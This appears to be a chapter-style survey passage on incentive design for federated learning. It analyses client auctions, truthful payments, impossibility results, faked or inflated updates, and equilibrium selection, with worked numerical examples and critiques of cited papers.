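The server in this game minimises loss within a budget. Clients' costs affect its choices only through the payments clients require, and their benefits only through what it can charge for them.

The four clients in the table have equally useful data and equal costs, so reaching any given loss costs least when they all join equally often. If each joined 43% of the rounds, the upper limit on the loss would be the same as in the table and their total cost would be 3.8% lower. Instead, the clients that value the model most train least, because the server raises money by charging them to join.

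Luo and colleagues prove that the server always spends its whole budget, so the budget also determines how much training takes place, whether or not that amount is worthwhile. Counting only the four clients' own values, welfare is highest when each joins 67% of the rounds. A budget of 0.054 buys much less participation than that, and a budget of 7.4 would bring all four into every round.

They tested the prices on 40 Raspberry Pis, training logistic regression on three datasets in which clients held different amounts and kinds of data. The table gives the seconds needed to reach a fixed loss under the same budget, averaged over 20 runs:

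| Data | Luo and colleagues' prices | Prices proportional to data size | One price for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 711 | 791 | 903 |
| MNIST | 926 | 1,384 | 1,969 |
| EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 1,448 | 1,758 | 2,735 |

Their prices saved 10% to 33% of the time compared with paying by data size, and 21% to 53% compared with a single price. For a fixed accuracy on MNIST, they saved 77% of the time compared with a single price. The paper's introduction gives 69%, which matches none of the measured times. When the average value clients placed on the model rose from 0 to 80,000, the number of clients paying the server rose from zero to five.

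This is good evidence that the upper limit helps a server decide whose participation to buy, even though it is only a stand-in for the loss. But the researchers calculated how often each device would join and then ran the training, so the test doesn't show how owners would respond to the prices.

### Posting a price without knowing the cost

A server that doesn't know a client's cost can still make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The client has no reason to lie, because it only has to accept or refuse. The difficulty is choosing the price.

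Suppose that one client's participation is worth 60 to the server, and its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Expected welfare is highest if the server offers 60, because the client then accepts exactly when its cost is below 60. But the server would gain nothing at that price. Its own expected gain from offering a price p, (60 − p) · p/100, is highest at p = 30, where expected welfare is 13.5 instead of 18. The server offers less than the client's participation is worth because a higher price also increases what it pays a client that would have accepted less.

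With several clients, the server can do better by letting their bids against each other set the price.

### An auction among the ten clients

Suppose the ten clients' costs run from 16 to 43 in steps of 3, and each client knows only its own cost. The server receives the model's total value, 10 · v(K), perhaps because it sells the model, and the clients care only about their payments and costs.

The server asks the clients for their costs and picks the group with the highest reported welfare. The fourth client adds 30 to the total value at a cost of 25, and the fifth would add 20 at a cost of 28. The server therefore picks clients 1 to 4, for a welfare of 480 − 82 = 398.

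The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction (VCG), the standard form of Groves's scheme, pays each winner the amount by which its presence improves the outcome for everyone else. With client 1 in the group, the other winners' costs are 66, so the outcome for everyone else is 480 − 66 = 414. Without client 1, the server would use client 5 instead, and the outcome would be 480 − 94 = 386. Client 1 receives the difference, 28. The other three winners also receive 28 each, because client 5 would replace any of them. The server pays 112 in total for work that costs the clients 82.

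Here is what happens to client 3, whose true cost is 22, if it reports something else:

| Reported cost | Does client 3 train? | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 28 | 6 |
| 22 | Yes | 28 | 6 |
| 27 | Yes | 28 | 6 |
| 29 | No | 0 | 0 |

Its report affects only whether it wins, and it wins exactly when it reports less than 28. Client 5 can't gain by lying either. To win, it would have to report less than 25. It would then displace client 4 and receive 25, which is 3 less than its cost.

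The payment can't exceed 30, the value that a fourth participant adds. If client 5's cost were 35, the server would do without a fourth participant rather than hire client 5, and each winner would receive 30.

The server pays 30 more than the clients' costs because it does not know those costs. If it knew the cut-off lay between 25 and 28, it could post a price of 26 and get the same four clients for 104.

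### When clients agree on their reports

Each client acting alone does best by reporting its true cost, but a group can gain by lying. If client 5 reported 30 instead of 28, it would lose nothing, because it isn't hired either way. The four winners would each receive 30 instead of 28, and they could share the extra 8 with client 5.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) observed this on a larger scale in *Incentivized Truthful Communication for Federated Bandits*. Their clients learn by trial and error which of several options works best, such as which article to recommend, and the server pays them to share what they have learned. In simulations with 25 clients, one client that misreported its cost gained nothing. The server's total payments rose when many clients overstated their costs together.

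If a server must reach a fixed target and cannot do so without a particular client, nothing limits the payment that client can demand. The server in the ten-client example is less exposed because it can drop the fourth participant. Wei and colleagues show that a loose enough target avoids the problem, but leave open whether a client could overstate its cost round after round until it became indispensable.

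### Why approximate winners need different payments

VCG payments guarantee honest cost reports only if the server finds the best group of clients. This is easy when clients have identical data, because the server takes the cheapest ones, but in general the search may be too slow. A server that uses a faster, approximate method and keeps the VCG formula can reward clients for misreporting their costs.

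In the earlier example of three hospitals, the greedy method fails because it picks the large hospital alone, although the two small ones would give a higher welfare, 38. The large hospital's data are worth 60, so the VCG formula pays it 60 − 38 = 22, which is 8 less than its cost of 30. It would do better to report a cost of 60 and lose the auction.

Wei and colleagues remedy this with two rules from auction theory. The selection must be monotone, meaning that a winner that lowers its bid still wins, and the server must pay each winner its critical value, the highest bid with which it would have won. In the hospital example, the greedy method picks the large hospital for any bid up to 41, so the server pays it 41. The hospital gains 11 and has no reason to lie. The server still selects the worse group, but it can trust the bids.

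Wei and colleagues' own mechanism raises a budget step by step until the selected clients bring enough new data, and pays those clients their critical values. The server can bring the clients' total cost as close as it likes to the minimum, but only by accepting a somewhat looser data target. The hard part was proving that the selection is monotone, because a lower bid can also change the budget at which the search stops.

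### Bidding for particular rounds

In *A Truthful Procurement Auction for Incentivizing Heterogeneous Clients in Federated Learning*, Zhou, Pang and colleagues let clients submit bids that state a price, a period when the client is available, the number of rounds it will train in that period, and how accurately it will solve its local training problem. The server selects bids to get a fixed number of clients in every round at the lowest total cost. Even a simplified version of this problem is as hard as set cover, the classic problem of finding the cheapest collection of sets that together include every item on a list, which no known method solves quickly in every case. The full problem is harder still because the server also chooses the number of rounds, and less accurate local training requires more of them.

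The auction tries each possible number of rounds in turn. For each, it repeatedly picks the bid with the lowest price per place still open, and it finally keeps the cheapest schedule. The server pays a winner the next-lowest price per place, multiplied by the number of places it fills. In the paper's example there are three rounds with one place each:

- Client 1 asks 2 dollars for one round, either round 1 or round 2.
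- Client 2 asks 6 dollars for rounds 2 and 3.
- Client 3 asks 5 dollars for any two of the three rounds.

The prices per place are 2, 3 and 2.50. Client 1 wins round 1 and receives 2.50. Client 3 then beats client 2 for the other two rounds and receives 2 · 3 = 6.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the auction is truthful because these payments are critical values. They are in this example, but not always. Suppose there are two rounds with one place each. Clients A and C ask 2 and 10 for round 1, and clients B and D ask 3 and 12 for round 2. The server picks A first and pays it 3, because B has the next-lowest price. But A competes only with C, so it would have won with any bid below 10. If A asks for 5, the server picks B first, then picks A over C and pays A 10, which is 7 more than before. To remove the incentive to overbid, the server would have to pay A its critical value of 10.

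In simulations with 1,000 clients making five bids each, the auction's total cost stayed below 1.3 times the optimum. This is far better than the paper's theorem guarantees, since the bound includes a factor of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/T for T rounds. That factor is already 3.9 for 26 rounds, the number with the lowest total cost in the simulations. The often-quoted 75% saving is relative to accepting clients in the order they become available. The saving was 40% relative to an earlier online auction and 10% relative to a simpler greedy rule. The simulations treated bids as true costs, so they don't test whether clients would bid honestly.

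### Hiring within a budget

Neither VCG nor the auction for rounds limits what the server pays. *CARE* (Liu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents auctions for several servers with limited budgets. Clients that share a wireless channel slow one another down, and clients with data from the same source add little variety, so each server may hire only a limited number from each such group. Each client has a reputation score based on past work, and the auctions aim to maximize the total score of the clients hired.

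In CARE-CO, the servers pool their budgets. The auction ranks clients by bid per unit of reputation, from lowest to highest, and goes down the list as long as the budget could pay everyone it could hire so far at the latest client's rate. At each step, it finds the best allowed assignment by solving a network-flow problem, for which fast methods exist. For each unit of reputation, a winner receives the next client's rate or an equal share of the budget, whichever is lower.

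If the ten clients with costs from 16 to 43 have equal reputations and combine well, one server gets these results:

| Budget | Clients hired | Payment to each | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3 | 25 | 393 |
| 100 | 4 | 25 | 398 |
| 112 | 4 | 28 | 398 |
| 400 | 9 | 43 | 288 |

With a budget of 90, the auction hires only three clients, although the four cheapest have total costs of 82. It has to pay clients more than their costs, because paying each one only its own cost would give them all a reason to ask for more. With a budget of 400, it hires nine clients, although welfare is highest with four, because the servers in this model buy as much reputation as their budget allows.

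Liu and colleagues prove that CARE-CO is truthful, stays within the budget and leaves no client worse off. If all clients have equal reputations, the clients it hires have at least a third of the total reputation that a server with the same budget could get if it knew the costs. If the highest reputation is ten times the lowest, the guarantee falls to a twelfth.

CARE-NO is for servers that keep their budgets separate. It sorts clients into bands of similar reputation and finds the lowest price in each band at which the servers can fill all the jobs they can afford. It then hires only from one band, picked at random. Its guarantee is much weaker, and with five servers and the band width used in the tests, it can be as low as 1/110 of the best possible reputation.

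The tests used 120 clients, some with many wrongly labelled images. With pooled budgets, the models' average accuracy was 32% higher than under an older auction that the researchers had adapted to several servers, and 84% higher than with random prices. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the advantage over the older auction was negligible when two servers were hiring (79.7% accuracy against 79.6%) but large with twelve (78.9% against 56.0%). Part of the gain arose because the older auction wasn't designed for several servers or for clients that combine badly.

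### What private information makes impossible

The VCG auction costs the server 112, which it can afford because it owns a model worth 480. If the model's value goes to the ten clients instead, the server has to collect the money from them, and they can lie about what the model is worth to them.

In the 1970s, the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that this problem has no general solution. If clients may have any values at all, only Groves payments always produce the best choice and make honesty each client's best strategy whatever the others report. No version of these payments adds up to zero in every case, as exact budget balance requires.

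Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that the three goals become compatible under a weaker kind of truthfulness, where honesty only has to be a client's best choice on average, given its beliefs about the others. But their payment rule can leave some clients worse off than if they had stayed out.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite closed this gap in 1983 for trade between one seller and one buyer. Each knows only what the good is worth to them, the two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. No voluntary scheme without outside money can then guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens, even if honesty only has to be each side's best choice on average.

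Suppose one hospital's cost of training and one company's value for the result are each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. If the cost is 40 and the value is 60, under VCG the company pays 40 and the hospital receives 60, so someone else must supply the missing 20. Without outside money, the best possible scheme allows a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, so this pair would not trade. On average, this scheme achieves 84% of the possible gains.

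In Wang and Yen's *Incentive-Aware Resource Allocation Using Double Auction for Many-to-Many Federated Learning*, several servers and clients send bids for data and processor speed to a broker, which adjusts its prices until the bids settle. Wang and Yen claim that the auction maximizes welfare, induces truthful bidding, keeps participation voluntary and brings in enough to cover its payments. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because they assume that every bidder takes prices as given and ignores the effect of its own bid on them.

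That assumption matters most when there are few bidders. Suppose a server values its first unit of data at 10 and each further unit at 1 less, while the client's cost of supplying one more unit rises from zero at the same rate. If both take the price as given, they trade 5 units at a price of 5, and the server gains 12.5. A server that accounts for its effect on the price asks for only 3.33 units, which lowers the price to 3.33 and raises its gain to 16.7. Total welfare falls from 25 to 22.2. Wang and Yen's simulations had 4 to 12 clients and 2 to 20 servers, some of which could probably influence prices. The simulations calculated payoffs from formulas and trained no models, so the bidders could not behave strategically.

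Each of the other mechanisms gives up something too:

| Mechanism | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| VCG auction | Budget balance, since the server needs its own money |
| Luo and colleagues | Private information, and the highest welfare |
| Zhou and colleagues | The exact optimum, and truthfulness in some cases |
| CARE | The highest welfare, since it buys reputation within a budget |
| Wang and Yen | Bidders that try to influence prices |
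| Murhekar and colleagues | Private costs |
| SWAN | Private costs, and clients that value the model differently |
| Tang and Wong | Proof that self-interested clients would follow the algorithm |
| Externality mechanism | Honesty as the best strategy whatever others do, since clients must find an equilibrium |

### Faked and manipulated participation

Even if an auction gets clients to report their costs honestly, it can't ensure that they do the work. A client with no data could join the ten-client auction, bid zero, displace client 4 and receive 25 for sending back an invented update. Zhou and colleagues assume that the server notices when a client trains less than it promised and refuses to pay. Their argument that clients won't exaggerate their accuracy or availability depends on this assumption.

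Refusing payment isn't enough if the server checks only some clients. Suppose it detects a fake with probability s, withholds the payment p and keeps a deposit F. A client with training cost c then prefers to do the work if

s · (p + F) ≥ c

Client 4 has a cost of 25 and is paid 28. Without a deposit, the server would have to catch 89% of fakes to keep it honest. With a deposit of 72, catching 25% is enough. A participant with no data can't train honestly, so the server must make faking unprofitable for it, which requires catching 28% of fakes with the same deposit. FLock requires clients to deposit tokens on the same principle.

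Larger deposits also make the check's mistakes more expensive for honest clients. If the check wrongly fails 5% of them, an honest client loses 5 on average under these terms. Client 4 makes a profit of only 3, so it would leave. Clients with unusual data are the most likely to be failed wrongly, and their data may be the most useful.

*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy et al., 2024) shows that a client that does train may still want to alter its update, even if it cares only about its own accuracy. In the paper's example, four clients train a model with a single parameter. Their total loss is lowest when the parameter is 1.25, but client 1's own loss is lowest at 0. If client 1 triples its gradients, the shared parameter settles at about 0.94. Client 1's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while client 3's rises from 3.69 to 5.39 and the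 total rises by 6%.

Their remedy is a charge in every round:

charge = C · (squared size of own update − average squared size of the others' updates)

The charges add up to zero, so the server needs no money. For bowl-shaped losses, Chakarov and colleagues prove that a client gains little by inflating its updates if everyone else is honest. They tested the charge on image recognition, next-character prediction and tweet sentiment. One of three large clients inflated its updates by up to three times, and a large enough charge removed the benefit. On the tweets, inflating updates had brought little benefit even without the charge.

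This charge would make faked participation more profitable, because a client that sends an update of zero has the smallest possible update, so the others pay it. The proofs exclude this case by assuming that clients never shrink their updates, so a server using the charge would need a separate check that each client had trained. Honest clients with unusual data may also have large updates and pay for them, although Chakarov and colleagues prove a limit on how much they pay.

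Manipulation does more damage when clients join at different rates. If a client joins only a tenth of the rounds, the correction by Luo and colleagues gives its updates ten times the weight, even if they are fabricated.

*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies rewards that depend on measured performance. If clients know the test, they can improve their scores without making the model more useful. The paper recommends combining public tests with private ones and giving clients only limited information about the results. It also offers a simple rule for dividing a limited number of audits among clients, which achieves at least 63% of the best possible detection of those most able to manipulate their scores. Penalties should be strong enough to deter harmful manipulation but not so severe that they discourage useful cooperation such as data sharing.

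Privacy protection makes all these checks harder. Secure aggregation, which Kim and colleagues list among the common safeguards, lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. The server then cannot compare one client's update with the others', as Chakarov and colleagues' charge requires, or test it separately. Researchers are working on cryptographic and statistical proofs that a client did the training, which could restore some of this oversight without revealing the data.

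## Several equilibria and how to reach the best one

The same payments can support more than one equilibrium, so clients can end up with a poor outcome even if they report their costs honestly and do all the work they promised. This happened with SWAN when two types of client each waited for the other to start. Proving that the best outcome is an equilibrium shows that clients would stay there once they reached it, but doesn't show that they would reach it.

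### A model that takes five clients

In a second made-up example, ten identical clients again decide whether to train at a cost of 25. This time only participants receive the model, and it is worth 6K to each of them when K clients train.

| Clients that train, K | Value to each participant | Payoff to each participant | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | −19 | −19 |
| 2 | 12 | −13 | −26 |
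| 3 | 18 | −7 | −21 |
| 4 | 24 | −1 | −4 |
| 5 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 60 | 35 | 350 |

Clients that stay out get nothing, so nobody can free ride, but there are still two equilibria. In one, nobody trains, because a client that trained alone would lose 19. In the other, all ten clients train and each gains 35, which a client would lose by leaving.

A fourth client would lose 1 by joining the training, but a fifth would gain 5, and each later client would gain more. Until the fifth joins, the four already training lose 1 each, so if one of them leaves, the others will leave too.

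Each client's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. If it expects each of the other nine to train with probability p, its expected payoff from training is 6 · (1 + 9p) − 25, which is positive when p is above about 35%.

Paying clients their external effects doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. A newcomer raises the model's value by 6 for each client already training, so the first client's external effect is zero and it would still lose 19 by training. The payments do make training worthwhile from the third client on, instead of the fifth. They are also expensive: with all ten clients training, the server would pay each of them 54, or 540 in total.

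### Paying the first four clients

Suppose the server offers four clients subsidies of 19, 13, 7 and 1 for training, plus a bonus of 0.1 each. The client offered 19 gains by training even if nobody else does. The client offered 13 can infer this, so it expects at least two participants and a model worth 12, and with the subsidy it gains too. The same reasoning brings in the other two. A fifth client then joins without a subsidy, and so do the rest. The only equilibrium is for all ten to train, and it costs the server about 40.

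Economists call this approach divide and conquer. In 1999 Ilya Segal analysed contracts between one party and many others whose choices affect one another. In 2004 Eyal Winter showed that when each team member's effort makes the others' effort more valuable, the cheapest way to make full effort the only equilibrium can be to pay identical people differently. In the example, a flat subsidy would have to be 19 for each of the ten clients, or 190 in total.

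The clients can fund the subsidies themselves. The sixth client can count on five others, so it would still join for any fee below 36 − 25 = 11, and later clients would accept higher fees. Charging each of the last five clients slightly more than 8 covers the subsidies.

This scheme depends on the server's estimate of the training cost. If the cost is really 26, the client offered 19.1 would lose 0.9 by training alone, so it may stay out, and then the others can't count on it. Larger subsidies protect against this error and add little to the server's spending. Subsidies of 24, 18, 12 and 6 add up to 60 and work for any training cost below 30.

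### Covering losses if too few join

The server can avoid paying subsidies by offering a guarantee. It promises to cover each participant's loss and add 0.1 if fewer than five clients train. A client that trains then gains 0.1 in that case and at least 5 otherwise, so it does best to train whatever it expects the others to do. All ten train, and the server pays nothing.

The clients must believe that the server could pay. The most it could owe is about 26, when exactly two clients train, so a modest deposit would be enough. The server also has to check that participants did the work, because otherwise a client could fake its update and collect 19 without spending 25.

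A cheaper variant starts training only when five clients have signed. But a client that signs alone gains nothing, so nobody signing is still an equilibrium. The variant also doesn't cover the engineering and legal work that organisations have to do before training.

### Expectations that come true

*Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (Hu, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) studies how participation changes when all clients expect the same number of participants, K. Each client joins if it values the model it expects more than its cost of joining, and h(K) is the number that join. All clients see this number, expect it next time, and decide again. An expectation is self-fulfilling if h(K) = K.

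To see how this works, keep the value of 6K but let the ten clients' costs be 10, 15, 16, 20, 22, 28, 45, 46, 50 and 52:

| Expected participants, K | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, 6K | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 | 48 | 54 | 60 |
| Actual participants, h(K) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The self-fulfilling numbers of participants are 0, 3, 6, 8 and 10. If clients expect four participants, five join, then six, and participation stays there. If they expect two, only one joins, and then none. The numbers 0, 6 and 10 are stable because participation returns to them after a small change. Hu and colleagues call an unstable number, such as 3 or 8, a tipping point. A tipping point is not a Nash equilibrium in this example because, with three clients training, the client with a cost of 20 would gain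 4 by joining.

They prove that if h never falls as K rises, and at least as many clients join as expected, then some number at or above the expected one is self-fulfilling. The proof follows the sequence K, h(K), h(h(K)) and so on. Each term is at least as large as the one before, and none can exceed the total number of clients, so the sequence must stop rising.

Hu and colleagues apply this to a task in which every client wants to estimate the same average from n measurements. Measurement noise has variance 1, and each client's own average departs from the shared one with variance σ². A client's gain from joining is then

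(1 − 1/K) · (1/n + σ²)

The paper's formula differs because of a sign error in the appendix. It approaches 1/n + 3σ² as K grows, which is more than the client's entire error. The corrected gain still rises with K, so the theorems hold, but it levels off quickly, and two clients already get half of the largest possible gain. With identical clients, the turning point would be at the fifth client only if the training cost were between 75% and 80% of that maximum.

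The server can use the tipping points to save money. In Hu and colleagues' main scheme, it covers the full costs of the cheapest clients until participation reaches a tipping point, then pays one more client to push participation past that point. In the example, it would pay four clients a total of 61 to get from zero to six participants, and three more clients a total of 141 to get from six to ten. Together these payments come to 202, compared with 304 to cover every client's cost.

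Hu and colleagues remark that the server could instead pay each client only the difference between its cost and its expected gain, which is much cheaper in this example. If clients are approached in order of cost and each can count on the earlier ones staying, the server has to pay only 4 to the first, 3 to the second and 3 to the seventh, so all ten clients join for a total of 10.

This approach requires each additional participant to make joining more attractive. When clients' data differ, a newcomer can instead make the model worse for the others, and these proofs then don't establish that a self-fulfilling number of participants exists or that participation converges to one. Hu and colleagues also list the lack of realistic learning problems as a limitation.

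### When everyone reacts at once

In *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, newcomers can do harm. Clients in its one-off game are evenly spaced along a line, and k\* neighbours take part in equilibrium. The paper also studies a repeated version of the game. After each round, the server announces how many clients took part and the average position of their data. Each client then works out whether it would have done better with the other choice, and all clients that regret their choice switch at the same time.

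Whatever the group's size, a client outside it joins if its distance from the group's average is less than e, the cost of training alone. A participant leaves if its distance is more than e · (1 − 1/K).

In one example, four neighbouring clients are at positions 0, 4, 8 and 12, and e = 7, so k\* is 3. If all four take part, their average position is 6, and the two end clients each have a cost of 7/4 + 6 = 7.75. This is more than 7, so both leave. With only the middle two left, either end client could cut its cost to 7/3 + 4 = 6.33 by joining. Both join, and the cycle repeats. If only one end client had left, the remaining three would have been in equilibrium.

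The paper proves that if at least one client takes part at the start, participation either settles at k\* or ends up alternating between k\* + 1 and k\* − 1. The proof assumes that k\* is unique and odd. In this example, the cycle raises the four clients' total cost only slightly, from 22 in equilibrium to alternating values of 23 and 25. The server could end the cycle by having each client that wants to switch do so with probability one half, since eventually only one of the two end clients would move.

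If no clients take part at the start, they stay in a worse equilibrium. With 20 clients, a spacing of 1 and e = 7.9, their total cost is 158 if nobody takes part and 103.4 in the equilibrium with 15 participants. No client gains by joining first, but none loses either, because taking part alone is the same as training alone. If one client near the middle of the line volunteered, seven neighbours on each side would join in one step. The critical-mass example is harder to start because the first client to join loses 19.

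### Why better replies settle in a potential game

Even if clients change their choices one at a time, they may never settle. The three clients in a circle, described earlier, had no equilibrium. In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined a class of games in which this cannot happen.

A potential game has a single function of everyone's choices, called the potential. When one client changes its choice and the others don't, the potential changes by exactly as much as that client's payoff does. In a weighted potential game, it changes by a fixed positive multiple of that amount. In both cases, a change that benefits the client making it raises the potential. If clients make only such changes, one at a time, no combination of choices can come up twice. If there are finitely many combinations, the changes must therefore end, and they end where no client can gain by changing alone.

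The critical-mass example is a potential game. The K-th client to join gets 6K − 25, and adding up these payoffs gives the potential:

P(K) = 3K² − 22K

The potential falls from 0 with no participants to −40 with four, then rises to 80 with ten. Clients deciding one at a time make whichever move raises the potential, so from fewer than four participants they drop out until none remain, and from more than four they join until there are ten. The first four clients to join would lose 19, 13, 7 and 1, so the 40 that the server spends on subsidies equals the total fall in the potential.

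If each client's payment equals its effect on everyone else's welfare, the potential function of the participation game is total welfare. The poor group at which clients can stop is therefore a local maximum of welfare, lower than the best one.

### A small change in reward, a large change in effort

In *Nonlinear Equilibrium Transitions in a Potential Game Model for Federated Learning*, Liu, Wang and Zuazua (2026) use a potential game to predict how hard clients will work. Each client chooses its number of training passes per round, s_i. With m clients that hold equal amounts of data, client i gets

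(λ/m) · s_i · Σ s_j − α_i · s_i²

The first term is its reward, which grows with everyone's effort, and λ is a reward factor that the server sets. The second term is its cost.

If all clients have the same α and each makes x passes, a little more effort raises a client's reward at the rate λx(m + 1)/m and its cost at the rate 2αx. Both rates are proportional to x, so which one is larger doesn't depend on x. Every client wants to do less until it reaches its minimum if λ is below 2αm/(m + 1), and more until it reaches its maximum if λ is above that value. If λ equals that value, any common level of effort that all clients can choose is an equilibrium.

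When clients have different costs, the change is less extreme, but the jump remains. The researchers calculated the equilibrium for 1,000 clients whose α ranged from 1 to 2. Each client had to make at least one pass, and its maximum was between 20 and 30. They then trained models with the equilibrium amounts of effort. In the table, the server's cost per client is calculated from the reward formula, and IMDB is a collection of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative.

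| Reward factor, λ | Average passes | Reward per client and round | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | 1.00 | 2 | 43.4% | 53.5% |
| 2.90 | 1.32 | 5 | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| 2.91 | 16.41 | 784 | 55.8% | 79.6% |
| 4.69 | 25.05 | 2,943 | 56.1% | 81.9% |

Increasing the reward factor by 0.01 raises average effort twelvefold and the server's bill more than 150-fold. Beyond that jump, paying nearly four times as much adds 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Liu, Wang and Zuazua recommend a factor slightly above the threshold, which makes sense if the server can afford the jump. A server with a smaller budget can't get moderate effort with this reward rule, because effort jumps from low to high.

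The payoffs leave out the value of the model, so the game can't show which level of effort is best for welfare. The test also assigned simulated clients the calculated effort instead of letting them choose it.

Liu, Wang and Zuazua prove that the equilibrium is unique at every value of λ except possibly the threshold. Uniqueness depends on requiring each client to train for at least one pass. If clients could choose zero passes, nobody training would again be an equilibrium at the factors in the table, because a client earns almost nothing by training alone. The result therefore covers only how much clients train once they have joined, and the server still needs another way to get them to join.

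### Paying clients by their partners

Clients can also be stuck in the wrong groups. Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, considers clients that split into groups, each training its own model. The server assigns every pair of clients i and j a value v_ij, possibly negative. It pays each client its cost plus the sum of its pair values with the other members of its group.

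The potential is the sum of the pair values inside all the groups. When a client switches groups, the potential loses the client's pair values with the old group and gains those with the new one, so it changes by the same amount as the client's payoff. If clients move only when doing so raises their own payoff, the moves must therefore end at a stable arrangement, although this could take exponentially many moves in the worst case.

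A stable arrangement may still be poor. In a case based on Hasan's construction, clients 1 and 2 have a pair value of 3, as do clients 3 and 4, while every other pair has a value of −1. In one group of four, each client gets 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. A client that left would be alone and get 0, so none of them leaves. Each would get 3 if they split into the two pairs with value 3.

Hasan requires that the payments to each group not exceed what the group produces. The server keeps the rest, and this amount puts an upper bound on the welfare loss. If the server would keep at most a fifth of total welfare in the best arrangement, some stable arrangement achieves at least four fifths of the maximum. With no limit on what the server keeps, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

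The test used four clients with 800 to 3,200 CIFAR-10 images each and different mixes of object types. For each of five random data splits, Hasan trained a small neural network 25 times with each of the 15 possible groups of clients and converted accuracy into money at a fixed rate. Hasan could then find the best arrangement by comparing all 15 ways to divide the clients into groups.

| Arrangement | Average welfare over five splits |
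|---|---|
| Best possible | 20.7 |
| Pair payments | 20.7 |
| Every client alone | 20.1 |
| IFCA, which groups clients with similar data | 18.2 |
| One group of four with federated averaging | 15.3 |

With pair payments, the best arrangement was the only stable one in all five splits, so the price of stability was one. Clients reached it in at most four moves. In three splits, the best arrangement was for every client to train alone, and in the other two it was one pair and two single clients. The result therefore mainly shows that the payments don't force clients into bad groups, and is weaker evidence that they help form good ones. The gain over training alone was 3%.

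If the members of each group share what it produces equally, three of the five splits have no stable arrangement, and every sequence of moves that Hasan tried in those cases cycled. Equal sharing seems natural and always balances the budget, but it has no potential function to guarantee that the moves end.

The price of stability depends on how much accuracy is worth. When Hasan reduced the value of accuracy to a fifth of its original level, two of the splits did not meet the requirement that each client get a net benefit from training alone. In the other three, the price of stability ranged from 1.04 to 1.29. The method also needs an estimate of what each group would produce, and with 20 clients a server could not get one by training every possible group. Hasan assumes that the server knows the clients' costs.

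### Adjusting the amount of data during training

In the schemes above, clients decide how much to contribute apart from the training itself. Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, combine the two in an algorithm called IncentFedAvg. In each round, every client trains on part of its data and sends back the updated model. It also sends the number of examples it will use next time:

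new amount = old amount − step · (marginal cost − marginal benefit)

If a client's last example cost more than the benefit it brought, the client uses fewer examples next time, within a fixed minimum and maximum. The server announces how many examples each client used and weights the models by these numbers when it averages them, without any payments.

The main theorem assumes that the game is strongly monotone. If N and N′ are any two lists of the clients' amounts, and F lists each client's marginal cost minus its marginal benefit, this means

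(F(N) − F(N′)) · (N − N′) ≥ μ · |N − N′|²

for some positive μ. In practice, a client's own data must lose value to it quickly enough to outweigh the influence of other clients' choices. There is then only one equilibrium. The distance from it shrinks by a fixed proportion or more in every round, provided that the step is small enough. If F can change at most twice as fast as μ requires, with μ = 0.5, a step of 0.5 cuts the distance by at least an eighth per round and brings it below 1% after 35 rounds.

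The model improves at the same time. Maleki and colleagues assume that each client's loss is smooth and that the random errors in its training steps are limited. If the losses are convex, training then approaches the best model. If they aren't, training approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the model, provided the clients' training directions don't differ too much. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the clients' data amounts settled and the models' accuracy was competitive.

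The main theorem does not cover one of the paper's own payoff functions, in which each training example brings a client a constant benefit at a constant cost. For an image classifier, a client's benefit from one of its own examples is the sum of the squared shares of each class in its data. This is 0.5 for a client with two digits in equal numbers and 0.1 for a client with all ten in equal numbers. If an example costs 0.3, the first client contributes more data every round until it reaches its maximum, and the second reduces its contribution to the minimum.

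This equilibrium isn't the welfare optimum. Suppose four clients have two digits each and one client has all ten. An example from the ten-digit client is worth 0.1 to each of the five clients, or 0.5 in total, which is more than the cost of contributing it. The client still contributes as little as it can, because it considers only its own benefit of 0.1. IncentFedAvg finds what clients would choose without payments, so it doesn't address free riding.

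When there may be several equilibria, Maleki and colleagues add a regularisation term to each client's update that pulls the amounts towards higher welfare. They reduce the term's weight each round, but more slowly than the step size, so the clients' own incentives determine the set of equilibria and the extra term determines which one is reached. If the welfare measure is strictly concave, the average of the amounts over the rounds converges to the equilibrium with the highest welfare. The guarantee for the model also requires the amounts themselves to converge. Clients also have to include the extra term, although it isn't in their own interest.

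The method requires the weaker assumption that the game is monotone, which is the condition above with μ = 0. In such a game, any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. This holds for the reward game at its threshold, where a continuous range of effort levels are all equilibria, but not for the critical-mass example. If each client could choose a level of participation between zero and one, with value and cost proportional to that level, nobody training and everybody training would both be equilibria. But if all ten clients were at one half, each would gain by doing more. Regularisation is therefore not guaranteed to move the clients from nobody training to everybody training, and the server would need subsidies or a guarantee to start them off.
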